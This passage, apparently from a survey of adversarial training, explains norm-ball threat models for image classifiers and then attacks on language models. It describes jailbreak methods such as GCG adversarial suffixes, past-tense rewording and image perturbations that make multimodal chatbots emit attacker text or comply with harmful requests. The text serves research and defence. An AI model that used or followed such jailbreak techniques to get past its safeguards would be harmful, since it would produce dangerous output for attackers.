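| Starting point | A picture that the attacker did not choose | The broadcast |
| Allowed changes | At most 8/255 per pixel | Anything that leaves the match watchable |
| Knowledge | Weights, architecture, defence, loss and gradients | Perhaps only whether the filter shuts a stream down |
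| Out of reach | Training data, training procedure and weights | The same |
| Order | The attacker moves after training | The pirate moves after training, and again after each update |

Every entry in the camera's threat model becomes part of the optimisation. The starting point is an input x drawn from the training data, and the allowed changes are the set S = {δ : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255}. The goal is f(x + δ) ≠ y, where f gives the label the model chooses. This condition is either met or not, so it can't be used to measure whether a small step helps. The attack therefore maximises the usual loss, −log p(y | x + δ), which changes gradually. A targeted attack would instead minimise −log p(t | x + δ) for its chosen wrong label t.

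What the attacker knows determines how they can search for an adversarial input. An attacker with access to gradients can run PGD. An attacker who sees only the outputs has to estimate useful directions from queries, and according to NIST, recent methods of this kind typically need fewer than 1,000. The attacker cannot change the weights, so θ stays fixed during the inner problem. The max goes inside the min because the attacker acts after training.

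Some of the video filter's entries are just as easy to translate. If p is the probability that the filter gives to a match, the pirate wants to raise −log p(match | x′), where x′ is the altered stream. The pirate's ignorance of the weights does not get in the way of training either, since the developer has them. The trouble is the set:

S(x) = {x′ : a viewer can still watch the match in x′}

The definition inside the curly brackets is only an English sentence. PGD requires a test for whether a point has left the set and a way to find the nearest point inside it, and nobody can compute either from the sentence. The success criterion has a similar problem, because an attack succeeds only if the filter misses the stream and people can still watch it, and only people can check the second condition.

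A norm ball cannot define the set of changes the pirate may make. Viewers would hardly notice if the pirate shifted the whole picture by one pixel. But in a frame with a sharp edge between black and white, the shift turns some black pixels white, so its l-infinity norm is 1, the largest possible. A ball of radius 1 contains every possible picture, including a blank screen, so the right answer would not be the same for every picture in the ball.

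The developer can still write down part of the set. Let T(x; c, a, b) be the stream after cropping by c, tilting by a and brightening by b, with a range for each number. The search then adjusts only these three numbers and clips each to its range. Adversarial training on this set makes sense, but it prepares the filter only for these three changes. Pirates have also hidden films inside 360-degree videos, which a developer could easily have omitted.

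Gilmer and colleagues see no obvious function for deciding whether a change preserves content. Some of the best available measures of image similarity are themselves deep networks, whose robustness is what the test should measure. As a stopgap, they propose collecting several families of content-preserving changes and holding some out of training for the test. This shows how well a defence works against kinds of change it was not trained on, but it does not find the worst case, and they doubt that it would be enough against an intelligent attacker.

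### Whether norm balls match any real attacker

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences, many of them citing security as a motive, used roughly the same rules, under which the attacker may choose any point in a norm ball around a randomly drawn input. They could not find a convincing example of a real product or service whose attackers would need an undetectable change. A common example in the literature is a stop sign subtly altered to fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could instead knock the sign over or put a bag over it.

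Later incidents support them. NIST reports that ID.me, a service that verifies people's identity by their faces, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool it in the second half of 2020. People wore masks, used deepfakes or showed it pictures of somebody else. No norm ball around a genuine photograph describes these fakes.

Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which was the best defence of its kind at the time. They changed the background pixels without limit but left each digit and a narrow border around it untouched. A person could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a random line across the image fooled the network after a median of six tries, without access to its weights. Neither attack breaks the defence by the rule of Carlini and colleagues, because both change pixels by more than the defence's limit of 0.3.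 But they show that this limit has little to do with whether people can read the digits.

An even simpler attack is to change nothing and wait for a picture that the model gets wrong. Adversarial training can make this attack easier, because it usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures.

Goodfellow, who also co-wrote this paper, disagrees with his co-authors on how much this matters. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and transfer them to other models. He also thinks developers should weight clean accuracy and accuracy under attack by how often they expect an attack. For the CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues, training against PGD lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 7.9 points and raised accuracy under attack by 42.3 points. The robust network therefore makes fewer errors overall only if attacks make up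 more than 7.9 / (7.9 + 42.3), or about 16%, of the inputs. This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, and a developer who fears one disastrous error would accept the loss of clean accuracy at a much lower rate of attack.

The main argument for norm balls is that people can compare and check the results. Carlini and colleagues concede that these threat models are very limited, but think that a model which fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, similarly call norm-ball robustness necessary but not sufficient. This reasoning holds when the real attacker's set contains the norm ball, because enlarging a set can never lower the maximum over it. For example, a boxing match with faint noise is still watchable, so a filter that such noise can fool is also vulnerable to a pirate who finds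 the noise.

The reasoning is less convincing when the ball contains changes that the real attacker cannot use. For example, a small change to a program may stop it from running. NIST describes network security work in which attacks designed for continuous data, such as images, produced examples that could not occur in practice. A model's failure on such examples is weak evidence of how it would perform against real attackers.

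For language models, Schwinn and colleagues argue that researchers should break the problem into parts with measurable objectives. Researchers could test only whether an attack can make a model use slurs, which are much easier to detect than harm in general. Or they could train a model to withhold a key unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. They would then know that a successful prompt exists, so if a search found none, they would know without a judge that the search had failed. With a vague goal such as "harmful output", a failed attack could mean that the model is robust, that the search is weak or that the judge made a mistake.

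Schwinn and colleagues also give the main objection to their own proposal, which is that progress on simplified tasks can create a false sense of security. Image classifiers that did well against norm-ball perturbations have failed against simple colour changes. People also discovered that rewriting a harmful request in the past tense got it past most leading language models, a weakness that automatic attacks had not revealed.

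The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Rando and colleagues accept both studying real vulnerabilities and studying well-defined sub-problems, and ask researchers to state which they are doing. Gilmer and colleagues likewise suggest presenting much of the norm-ball work as machine learning research rather than security research. The two sides still dispute whether success on the sub-problems will carry over to real vulnerabilities, and the results on images are not encouraging. A good norm-ball score is poor evidence that a deployed system is secure, but it does show that a training method achieves its objective, which is worth knowing before anyone tries a harder one.

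### Worst cases without an attacker

Adversarial training can also be useful when nobody is attacking. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a search for failures may find it. If a strong search finds nothing, that is good evidence against accidental failures too.

The set S then describes what the designer does not know about the world, or does not want the model to rely on. Suppose every dog photograph in a training set went through the same software, which left a faint pattern in the pixels. The model cannot learn from this data whether "dog" means the animal or the pattern. A search within a small norm ball can erase the pattern and leave the animal visible, so training on the altered images pushes the model to rely on the animal.

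Wang and colleagues ask for a written statement here too, describing the operating conditions "without inventing an attacker". For a robot, these conditions include the disturbances it will meet, its sensor errors and how much its surroundings vary. Wang and colleagues also warn against presenting results on random corruption as evidence about an adaptive adversary.

Take a car that has to decide how far from a junction to start braking. Its stopping distance is v² / (2μg), where v is its speed, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the friction between tyres and road. The designer does not know μ, but expects it to lie between 0.4 on a wet road and 0.8 on a dry one. At 14 metres per second, about 50 kilometres per hour, the car needs 25 metres at the low end and 12.5 at the high end. A controller designed for the middle value, 0.6, would start braking at about 17 metres and overshoot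 on a wet road. The worst-case version is

min_θ max_{μ ∈ [0.4, 0.8]} L(θ, μ)

where L is the cost of overshooting the junction or stopping too early. If overshooting is by far the more costly, the controller learns to start at 25 metres, however often it rains. The price depends on the range that the designer writes down. If the range includes ice, with μ at about 0.1, the distance becomes 100 metres, and a car that cannot sense the friction will start braking that early on dry roads too.

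## Which inputs suit a distance limit on the attacker

A range of friction values makes a good perturbation set. Every value between 0.4 and 0.8 describes a road that could exist, and the car should stop before the junction on all of them. The range covers the roads that the designer expects, and the worst case is easy to find because it is always the lowest value. A norm ball around an input needs the same four properties:

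1. Valid steps: a small step from an input gives another possible input.
2. Label invariance: the right output is the same throughout the ball.
3. Coverage: the ball contains the changes that matter in use.
4. A workable search: the search is cheap enough to repeat at every update and strong enough to come near the true maximum.

A separate paper supports each of these conditions. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) address valid steps in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, where they contrast images, which form a continuous space, with text, which consists of discrete tokens. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) address coverage in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, where they point out that training against one set of changes assumes the attacker will use only those changes. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) explain in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple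 Perturbations* that a workable search is needed because training on weak attacks gives no robustness and the strongest attacks take too much computation to run at every update.

The min-max objective assumes label invariance, because it scores every x + δ against the same label y. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) studies what happens when this assumption is false.

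### When the norm and the right label disagree

Suppose an input has two coordinates and its correct label is the sign of the first. The inputs (0.2, 0) and (0.2, 1) are both positive, so a good model should ignore the change in the second coordinate. A ball of radius 0.2 or less around (0.2, 0) doesn't contain (0.2, 1), so training on it doesn't penalise a model for labelling (0.2, 1) negative. At ε = 0.3 the ball still doesn't contain (0.2, 1), but it does contain (−0.1, 0), which is negative, and the objective penalises the model unless it labels that input positive. No radius works under either the l2 or the l-infinity norm, because any ball large enough to contain (0.2, 1) also contains negative inputs.

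A reweighted norm does work, such as one that measures a change (a, b) by the larger of |a| and |b|/10. The harmless change then has size 0.1, while the label still flips only at 0.2, so a radius of 0.15 includes the harmless change and excludes every negative input. For an input closer to the boundary, |b| must be divided by a larger number, which at (0.05, 0) would have to be more than 20. Choosing that number also requires knowing which coordinate decides the label, which is what the classifier was supposed to learn.

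Tramèr and colleagues prove a general version of this last point. They call a distance aligned with the right labels if every input is closer to all inputs that share its label than to any input that doesn't. With such a distance, one could classify every input correctly by keeping one labelled example per class and giving each new input the label of the nearest example. Building the distance is therefore as hard as building a perfect classifier.

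The lemma rules out an aligned distance, one that separates all the harmless changes from all the harmful ones, but adversarial training doesn't need one. The reweighted norm isn't aligned either, because (5, 0) has the same label as (0.2, 0) but is much further from it than (−0.1, 0), which has a different label. Training needs only a useful set of changes that all preserve the label.

If the ball is too small, training leaves sensitivity errors, where the model changes its answer although the right answer has stayed the same. A ball that is too large trains the model to make invariance errors, where it keeps its answer although the right answer has changed.

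Tramèr and colleagues used human labellers to measure the invariance errors on MNIST. For each of 100 digits, a program looked for the closest training image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and made the original more like it within a fixed limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unaltered. An altered digit counted as relabelled if at least 70% of labellers gave it the same new label.

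| Limit on the change | Made by | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Few pixels (about 26 on average), each by any amount | Program | 55% |
| Every pixel by at most 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| Every pixel by at most 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| Every pixel by at most 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| Every pixel by at most 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

Mądry and colleagues used the limit of 0.3 for their MNIST network. So for at least a fifth of the digits, the usual ball contains an image that people read as a different digit, and the objective trains the network to classify that image as the original digit.

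Every robust network did worse on the relabelled digits than an ordinary network at each limit. Where only a few pixels had changed, the ordinary network matched people's new label on 80% of the images, and five robust ones matched it on between 27% and 58%. At a limit of 0.3 per pixel, the ordinary network matched it on 33% and the PGD-trained one on none. Each group has well under a hundred images, so the consistent direction of the difference matters more than the exact figures.

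One network has a certificate, meaning its designers proved that it gives at least 87% of test digits their original label under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 examples at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its labels matched people's only about 60% of the time. On the handmade examples, they matched 12% of the time. The proof is valid, but it treats the original label as correct, so it guarantees the wrong answer for the digits that people relabelled.

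A network can learn this and still score well on ordinary test digits because MNIST is very tidy. Its digits are centred and upright, so hardly any images lie near the boundary between two digits, and nothing in the test set exposes the mistake. Tidy data also makes crude features look reliable. The number of bright pixels should be a poor guide to whether a digit is an 8, but in MNIST it is fairly predictive, and noise of 0.4 per pixel does not remove that correlation.

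Even networks trained with a small radius (ε below 0.1) agreed with people about the altered digits less often than the ordinary network did, although those digits lay far outside the balls used in training. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training attack helped, since a network that has to ignore position can rely less on crude features. But networks trained this way against large changes still did worse than the ordinary one.

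### How large a ball photographs allow

In 2020, MNIST was the only vision task on which networks withstood changes big enough to alter what people see. Tramèr and colleagues expected the same trade-off on other tasks once networks there became robust enough. In one ImageNet photograph, an l2 change of 19 is already enough to replace a goldfinch with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is invisible. Any image dataset with small objects has this problem, because a small change is enough to cover a small object.

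In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022) distinguish three sizes of l-infinity ball for CIFAR-10. They treat changes of up to 8/255 as invisible, so the original label still applies. At 16/255, some attacked images keep their label and others start to look like something else. At 32/255, many have clearly changed class. In their example at 16/255, a frog has come to look partly like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training still trains the model to classify it as "frog".

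Such conflicting demands reduce accuracy. When Addepalli and colleagues raised the training radius from 8/255 to 16/255, the accuracy of standard PGD training on clean pictures fell from 81.12% to 64.93%, while its accuracy under a strong attack at 16/255 rose from 15.77% to 26.73%. With the TRADES loss, the same change lowered accuracy under that attack from 19.27% to 10.10%, so the network did worse at the radius it had trained for.

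Even an attack limited to 8/255 can stop people recognising the original object in some pictures, as the human study behind the 90% ceiling showed. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures on which AutoAttack had defeated their best network and showed the attacked versions to three people and to GPT-4, a language model that can read images. They counted a picture as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 pictures (28%) were invalid. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong label as the network because the attack had produced a recognisable object of another class, while the rest showed nothing clear.

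Excluding the invalid pictures raises the network's accuracy under attack from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimate for people from 90.46% to 96.46%. Both human figures assume that people would have recognised all 7,371 pictures that the network got right. The three people were members of the research team, and the attack was aimed at the network, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how well people would withstand an attack aimed at them. The study is more useful for estimating how often the benchmark's labels are wrong, since it found about 7% of the test set invalid.

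The problem gets worse as training succeeds. Against an ordinary network, the search usually returns something that looks like noise. Noise no longer fools a robust network, so the search has to draw features of another class. Addepalli and colleagues use this effect to produce label-changing pictures on purpose. Once the radius is large, their method alternates between two kinds of update. The first runs the search without penalising visible changes and trains the network towards a blend of its predictions on the clean picture and on a strongly attacked one, so the frog that looks partly like a deer may count partly as a deer. The second penalises visible changes during the search and trains the network to give the original label. The method beat earlier defences at both 8/255 and 16/255, but it uses the network's predictions in place of a human label, and those predictions may be wrong.

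### Stickers, rotations, sound and programs

Faint noise on photographs comes closest to meeting all four conditions. Other inputs and other changes fail at different points.

| Input and change | Valid steps | Label invariance | Coverage by a norm ball | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph, faint noise | Yes | For most pictures at 8/255 | Only if the attacker has to stay faint | PGD |
| Photograph, sticker | Yes | If the object stays visible | Poor | PGD, repeated for many positions |
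| Photograph, rotation or shift | Yes | For small angles | Poor | Try them all |
| Sound recording, faint noise | Yes | Yes, if quiet enough | Misses delays and echoes | PGD |
| Program file, changed bytes | No | No | Poor | No gradient leads from one working file to another |

A sticker changes a few pixels a lot. On a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a sticker of 50 by 50 covers 5% of the picture and can turn black pixels white, so no useful l-infinity ball contains it, just as none contains the one-pixel shift of the boxing match. A limit on the number of changed pixels fits better, but it also lets the attacker scatter changes anywhere or erase a small object. It is better to define the allowed changes directly, as any pattern inside a square of fixed size that doesn't cover the object. A search can then try different positions for the square and adjust the pattern by gradient steps.

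The problem becomes much easier when the set has only a few dimensions, as it does for rotations. A search over one angle and two shifts can try a grid of values, so it gets very near the true maximum without gradients. The range must still be small enough to preserve the label, since a 6 turned upside down is a 9. Tramèr and Boneh allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to three pixels. Their CIFAR-10 network trained on faint noise of 4/255 was 71.0% accurate under that noise, but only 8.7% accurate when the attacker could choose, for each picture, between noise and a rotation with a shift. A network trained only on rotations and shifts was 0% accurate under the noise.

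A sound recording is a list of numbers, and changing them slightly gives another playable recording. A distance limit therefore makes sense for faint noise added to speech, but it fits small delays poorly. Delaying a pure tone of 440 hertz by half a cycle, about a thousandth of a second, turns every peak into a trough. The l-infinity change is then the largest possible, yet no listener would notice. One fixed ε for the whole recording also fits poorly, because people miss a hiss under loud speech that they would hear in a pause. A natural repair is to reweight the norm to allow larger changes where the recording is loud.

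A distance limit suits program files even less. In the machine code of most desktop computers, the byte 116 can mean "jump if the last result was zero" and 117 "jump if it was not". Changing a byte by one can therefore reverse a decision in the program, and 116.5 isn't a valid byte. If the change stops a piece of malware from working, "malware" may no longer be the right label. Adding a thousand unused bytes to the end of a file usually leaves the program running exactly as before, but by most norms the new file is far from the original. A developer can still train against a list of edits that keep a program working, but such a list has no radius, and the search for an attack has to try combinations of edits.

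### Larger and better-shaped sets

If one ball leaves out changes that matter, an obvious fix is to train against several sets of changes at once. Tramèr and Boneh tried two versions. The first uses the worst change from any of the sets in each update, and the second averages the loss over the worst change from each set. They tested both on CIFAR-10, with faint noise in one set and rotations and shifts in the other. Against an attacker who can choose between the sets, the first version raised accuracy from 8.7% to 65.7%, and averaging did almost as well.

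This is a large gain, but training time grows in proportion to the number of sets. An attacker can also combine a smaller rotation with weaker noise. The combination belongs to neither set, and it lowered the accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0%. Combining noise limited by two different norms helped the attacker much less.

For some sets, robustness to one also conflicts with robustness to another. Tramèr and Boneh prove this for an artificial task. Suppose, for example, that an input has one strong coordinate, which usually equals the right label, +1 or −1, and 10,000 weak coordinates, each with a mean of only 0.02 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. For a positive input, the weak coordinates add up to about 200, give or take 100, so their sum is also a good guide to the label.

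An l-infinity attacker who moves every coordinate by 0.04 changes the typical sum from 200 to −200, but can lower the strong coordinate only from 1 to 0.96. An l1 attacker whose changes total at most 2 can flip the strong coordinate from 1 to −1, but can lower the sum by at most 2. A model that relies on the strong coordinate therefore resists the l-infinity attacker, and one that relies on the sum resists the l1 attacker. No model can do well against both, because any model's error rate averaged over the two attacks is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

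Results are better on real images. On CIFAR-10, separate networks reached 71.0% against l-infinity noise and 66.2% against l1 noise, and a single network trained on both reached 61.1% against an attacker who could choose either. Training on three norms at once worked badly on MNIST, because the network learned brightness thresholds like those of Mądry and colleagues, and below a threshold a search has no gradient to follow. PGD then found few successful attacks under the l1 and l2 norms, so the training loss looked good, but attacks that don't use gradients reduced accuracy to about 50%. A search that is strong enough for one norm can therefore be useless for another. Even where gradients exist, the textbook version of PGD for the l1 norm changes only one pixel per step, so Tramèr and Boneh had to design a faster version before they could train with it.

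Laidlaw and colleagues instead replaced the norm with a distance closer to human perception. To compare two pictures, they run both through an image network, rescale the activations in each layer, and take the straight-line distance between the two lists of activations. They checked this distance against about 14,000 judgements from online workers, who saw two pictures for a second each and said whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack, the correlation between the average distance and how often people noticed the change was 0.94, where 1 would be perfect.

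They then trained networks on ImageNet-100, a hundred classes from ImageNet, and tested them on five kinds of change: l-infinity noise, l2 noise, compression artefacts, small warps and recolouring. A network passes the combined test on a picture only if it withstands all five.

| Trained against | Clean pictures | l-infinity noise | All five kinds | Strongest perceptual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
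| l-infinity noise | 81.7% | 55.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| l2 noise | 75.3% | 46.1% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual changes | 72.6% | 45.0% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Perceptual training gave by far the best result on the five kinds together, although the network had trained on none of them. It lowered accuracy somewhat on clean pictures and under l-infinity noise. In the last column, the strongest attack that keeps within a small perceptual distance defeats this network almost every time. The perceptual set covers more of what matters, but it makes the inner problem harder, because there is no simple way to move a picture back to the nearest point within a perceptual distance. Training therefore uses a search that takes little compute but sometimes leaves the set, and the resulting network is far from robust on the whole set. The set also leaves out stickers, which people can see.

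Another weakness of the distance, which Gilmer and colleagues had foreseen, is that it comes from a neural network. Addepalli and colleagues found that, at large radii, the network Laidlaw and colleagues had used could not separate pictures that had kept their label from pictures that had lost it, but an adversarially trained network could. A good perceptual set thus seems to require a robust network, which is what the set was meant to produce. A developer can start with a modestly robust network and improve it in stages, as Addepalli and colleagues do, but this gives no assurance that the final set is right.

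All these sets cover only images close to real photographs. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examines the rest of image space. Its method starts from random noise and follows the gradient until a network classifies the image as, say, a cat with more than 90% confidence. The resulting images look like noise to people. By one measure, the images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network accepted as a given class varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible independent directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class.

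Part of that gap comes from the method, because searches that start from different noise and stop early end in different places. Still, gradient steps lead from random noise to a confident "cat", which would not happen if the network's concept of a cat matched the human one. Among 18 networks, the more robust ones accepted a lower-dimensional set of images, but even the most robust were far from the human figure. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that robustness requires closing this gap, though the correlation doesn't prove it. The narrower lesson for choosing a perturbation set is that training in balls around photographs leaves many nonsense images that a network will accept, which matters whenever an attacker may submit any image.

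### Pictures that a language model reads

Many chatbots now accept pictures as well as text. Typically, a vision encoder turns the picture into vectors, a small layer converts these to the form of token embeddings, and the language model processes them together with the prompt. The usual encoder in research is CLIP, which is trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. An attacker who can change the pixels can run a gradient search through all three components, so the picture gives them a continuous input to optimise, even though the system's text input is discrete.

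*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker for whom a norm ball makes sense. The attacker posts an altered picture online, an honest user asks a chatbot about it, and the chatbot replies with the attacker's text, such as a link to a fraudulent site. The user sees the picture too, so the attacker has a reason to keep the change faint. This example comes closer to requiring faint changes than any that Gilmer and colleagues found in 2018, although the attacker can also choose the starting picture.

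Their defence, FARE, retrains only the encoder. Write φ for the encoder in training and φ₀ for a frozen copy of the original. The loss on a picture x is

max ‖φ(z) − φ₀(x)‖₂², over all z with ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The search looks for the altered picture z whose vector is furthest from the one the original encoder gave for the clean picture, and training then moves z's vector towards that original. Because the original encoder supplies the target, training needs no labels. The objective still assumes label invariance, in that every picture in the ball should have the same vector. Training takes two passes over ImageNet with ten PGD steps per update, about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

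An earlier method, TeCoA, matches attacked pictures to texts that name the ImageNet classes, which ties the encoder to those classes. When the chatbot LLaVA captioned clean pictures from COCO, a standard collection, it scored 115.5 with the original CLIP, 102.4 with FARE and 88.3 with TeCoA. Higher scores mean closer agreement with captions that people wrote. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) also finds that TeCoA overfits, and proposes guiding the retraining with better text than class names.

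Schlarmann and colleagues then tried to make LLaVA output six exact messages, using 25 pictures for each. With the original CLIP, the attack succeeded every time at 2/255 and at 4/255. With FARE trained at 4/255, it never succeeded, even though the attack ran for 10,000 steps and the attacks used in training ran for ten. The number of steps matters, because a 500-step version was much weaker even against the original CLIP.

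Malik and colleagues tested such encoders in 2026 at twice that radius, 8/255, with a stronger attack designed only to make the caption worse. They also tested an encoder that was adversarially trained from the start on picture–text pairs from the web, without requiring it to stay close to the original CLIP. The table gives average caption scores on two collections. For two of its rows, Malik and colleagues also adversarially trained the whole chatbot, with three PGD steps per update.

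| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean pictures | Under attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 |
| Original CLIP, with adversarial training of the chatbot | 54.8 | 0 |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 |
| Adversarial from the start | 96.1 | 41.6 |
| Adversarial from the start, with adversarial training of the chatbot | 92.1 | 43.5 |

Starting from a robust encoder helped far more than anything done afterwards, and it reduced performance on clean pictures less than FARE did. By default, this training updates the language model and the connecting layer but leaves the encoder fixed. If a faint change to the picture can move the encoder's output almost anywhere, the later layers receive vectors that contain little information about the picture, and adjusting those layers' weights can't restore what was lost. That would explain why the training in the second row did only harm. Also updating the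 robust encoder lowered the score under attack from 43.5 to 35.1.

A distance limit again leaves out plausible attacks when the user is the attacker, because someone who attaches a picture to get a chatbot to answer a harmful request has no reason to keep the changes faint. Schlarmann and colleagues tested this attack with 40 harmful prompts at radii far beyond the 4/255 used in training. At 32/255, LLaVA complied with 28 of the prompts when it used the original CLIP and 16 when it used FARE. At 64/255, it complied with 36 and 23. Malik and colleagues also report much less toxic output under this kind of attack from their robust models, which were not trained against jailbreaks. So the protection extends well beyond the training radius, though it weakens with distance, and Schlarmann and colleagues warn that better attacks may reduce it.

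With the original CLIP as its image encoder, LLaVA still complied with 12 of the 40 prompts when the pictures were unaltered. It complied with 13 using FARE and 14 using TeCoA. A robust image encoder cannot prevent this, because the harmful request is in the text.

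## Why text does not fit a distance limit

Faint noise on a photograph comes close to meeting all four conditions for a norm ball. Text meets none of them.

The first difficulty is that a small gradient step may not end at a valid token. In a toy vocabulary of three tokens, "cat" has its embedding at (0, 0), "dog" at (1, 0) and "car" at (0, 1). A gradient step of 0.1 from "cat" towards "dog" lands on (0.1, 0), which is no token's embedding, and projecting that point to the nearest token returns the search to "cat". To reach "dog", the search has to cover more than half the distance in one step, and the gradient at "cat" is a poor guide to the loss that far away.

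Label invariance fails because no simple distance tracks meaning. One common encoding represents each token as a vector with a 1 in its own position and zeros elsewhere. Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* that replacing one token with another is then a change with an l2 norm of √2. This is true of any two tokens, so replacing "cat" with "kitten" is as large a change as replacing it with "bomb". Distances between embeddings carry more information, but words with opposite meanings often have similar embeddings because they appear in similar sentences.

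Counting changed words works no better. "How do I detect a forged passport?" and "How do I make a forged passport?" differ by one word, and a chatbot should answer the first and refuse the second. "What would it take to produce fake travel papers?" shares no words with the second question but should also be refused. Any limit loose enough to allow this rewording also allows the harmless question about detection.

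Coverage is also poor because prompts have no fixed length. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives about 10⁹⁰ possible strings at a length of only 20 tokens. Many jailbreaks set up a role-play, build up to the request over several turns, or bury it in a very long input, rather than starting from a given prompt.

The fourth condition, a workable search, is the one that researchers have measured. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) tested text searches on problems with known solutions. The researchers first tried huge numbers of short strings on GPT-2, a small language model, until they found some that made it produce a particular rare token. They then gave the same tasks to two leading search methods. The better one solved 11.1% and the other 3.1%. With ten times as many tokens to work with, the better one still solved only 30.6%. When the researchers attacked chatbots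 through pictures, PGD made the chatbots produce the chosen toxic text every time, in at most 500 steps.

### Images and language models compared

Schwinn and colleagues compare research on image classifiers with research on language models in several respects, four of which matter most for an adversarial objective.

| | Image classification | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints on the attacker | A norm limit, which is tractable but incomplete | None |
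| Success criterion | A wrong label | Harmful output, with no agreed definition |
| Automatic attacks | Generally reliable | Weak |
| Access | Usually the weights and code | Often only a company's interface |

The lack of constraints removes a useful check on experiments. An attacker with no limits can always fool an image classifier by swapping in a different picture, so if an unlimited attack fails, something is wrong with the attack. This check doesn't work for a chatbot, because an unlimited automatic search may fail on a model that a person can jailbreak by hand.

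The success criterion mixes what a model ought to do with whether it keeps doing it under attack. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure, but some developers never trained their models to avoid that. Those models do it without any attack, so the benchmarks count a design choice as a lack of robustness. Limited access causes a similar confusion. If a published attack stops working on a company's chatbot, outsiders can't tell whether the company made the model more robust or put a filter in front of it.

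The entry on attacks dates from early 2025, when human jailbreakers still beat the best automatic methods. Automatic attacks have since improved, as Chen and colleagues showed with adaptive prompt injections, so a failed attack is now somewhat better evidence. But a search over text still has no equivalent of the 100,000 PGD restarts that all ended at similar losses.

### A safe output instead of a stable label

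Rando and colleagues make a parallel argument and trace the missing constraint to a change in the goal. An image classifier should keep its label under small changes:

f(x + δ) = y for every δ in S

A chat model should avoid harmful output whatever prompt elicits it. If H is the set of harmful responses and V* the set of all token sequences of any length, the goal is

f(x) ∉ H for every x in V*

The first goal needs a limit on δ because, without one, replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog would count as an attack, even though the right answer has changed too. The second goal has no original input to stay close to. If a prompt gets a model to explain how to build a bomb, the model has failed, however far that prompt is from any other.

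One of the worst problems with images is that a large norm ball around a handwritten digit contains other digits, so training on it teaches wrong answers. Enlarging the set of prompts does not cause this problem for the second goal, since a harmful response stays harmful. A chatbot should never give instructions for making explosives, whereas an image classifier has to output "guacamole" for guacamole and never for a cat. Rando and colleagues report that some researchers therefore expect jailbreaks to be the easier problem.

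They reply that "never" is hard to define and check. Dangerous information can take many forms, and an attacker can split a harmful request into innocent-looking questions. The set of all prompts also contains trivial attacks that reveal no real weakness, such as pasting in a harmful text and asking the model to repeat it.

The input can matter too. Mazeika and colleagues note that a security developer and a ransomware gang might both request code for encrypting files. When they compiled HarmBench, they removed or altered such requests, so that hardly anyone would want the remaining ones answered. Aiming for a safe output to every prompt makes sense for those that remain. For requests like the one for encryption code, the right answer still depends on who is asking and why, so the problem of label invariance returns.

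Rando and colleagues also consider a compromise in which researchers study artificially limited attackers, such as ones who may only add a string of fixed length. They say the field has mostly studied realistic, unlimited attackers instead. Adversarial training requires such limits because its search has to run over a definite set.

### Training against added tokens

The obvious definite set is every string of m tokens that an attacker could add to the end of a harmful request. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, write it in the same form as the norm ball for images:

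T(x) = {δ : x; δ ∈ Vⁿ⁺ᵐ}

Here x is a request of n tokens, and the semicolon means that δ follows x. The set is finite and contains only prompts that someone could type, but it is hard to search.

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual search, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). GCG looks for added tokens that make the model likely to begin its response with a chosen string, such as "Sure, here is". At each step, it uses the gradient only to shortlist single-token replacements, then runs the model on the candidates and keeps the best one. The search therefore doesn't need the gradient to point exactly to a real token, but each step requires hundreds of runs of the model.

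When Zou and colleagues published GCG, they were pessimistic about adversarial training as a response. They wrote that developers of image systems almost never use such defences because they take too much computing, reduce ordinary accuracy and cover a narrow range of attacks. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) ran into the computing problem in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. Adversarial training for images takes fewer than ten gradient steps per update, while the text attacks of the time took thousands of model evaluations. So they instead mixed harmful prompts written by people into the fine-tuning data, with a refusal as the right response. Optimised attacks succeeded 96% of the time without these prompts and 95% to 96% with them.

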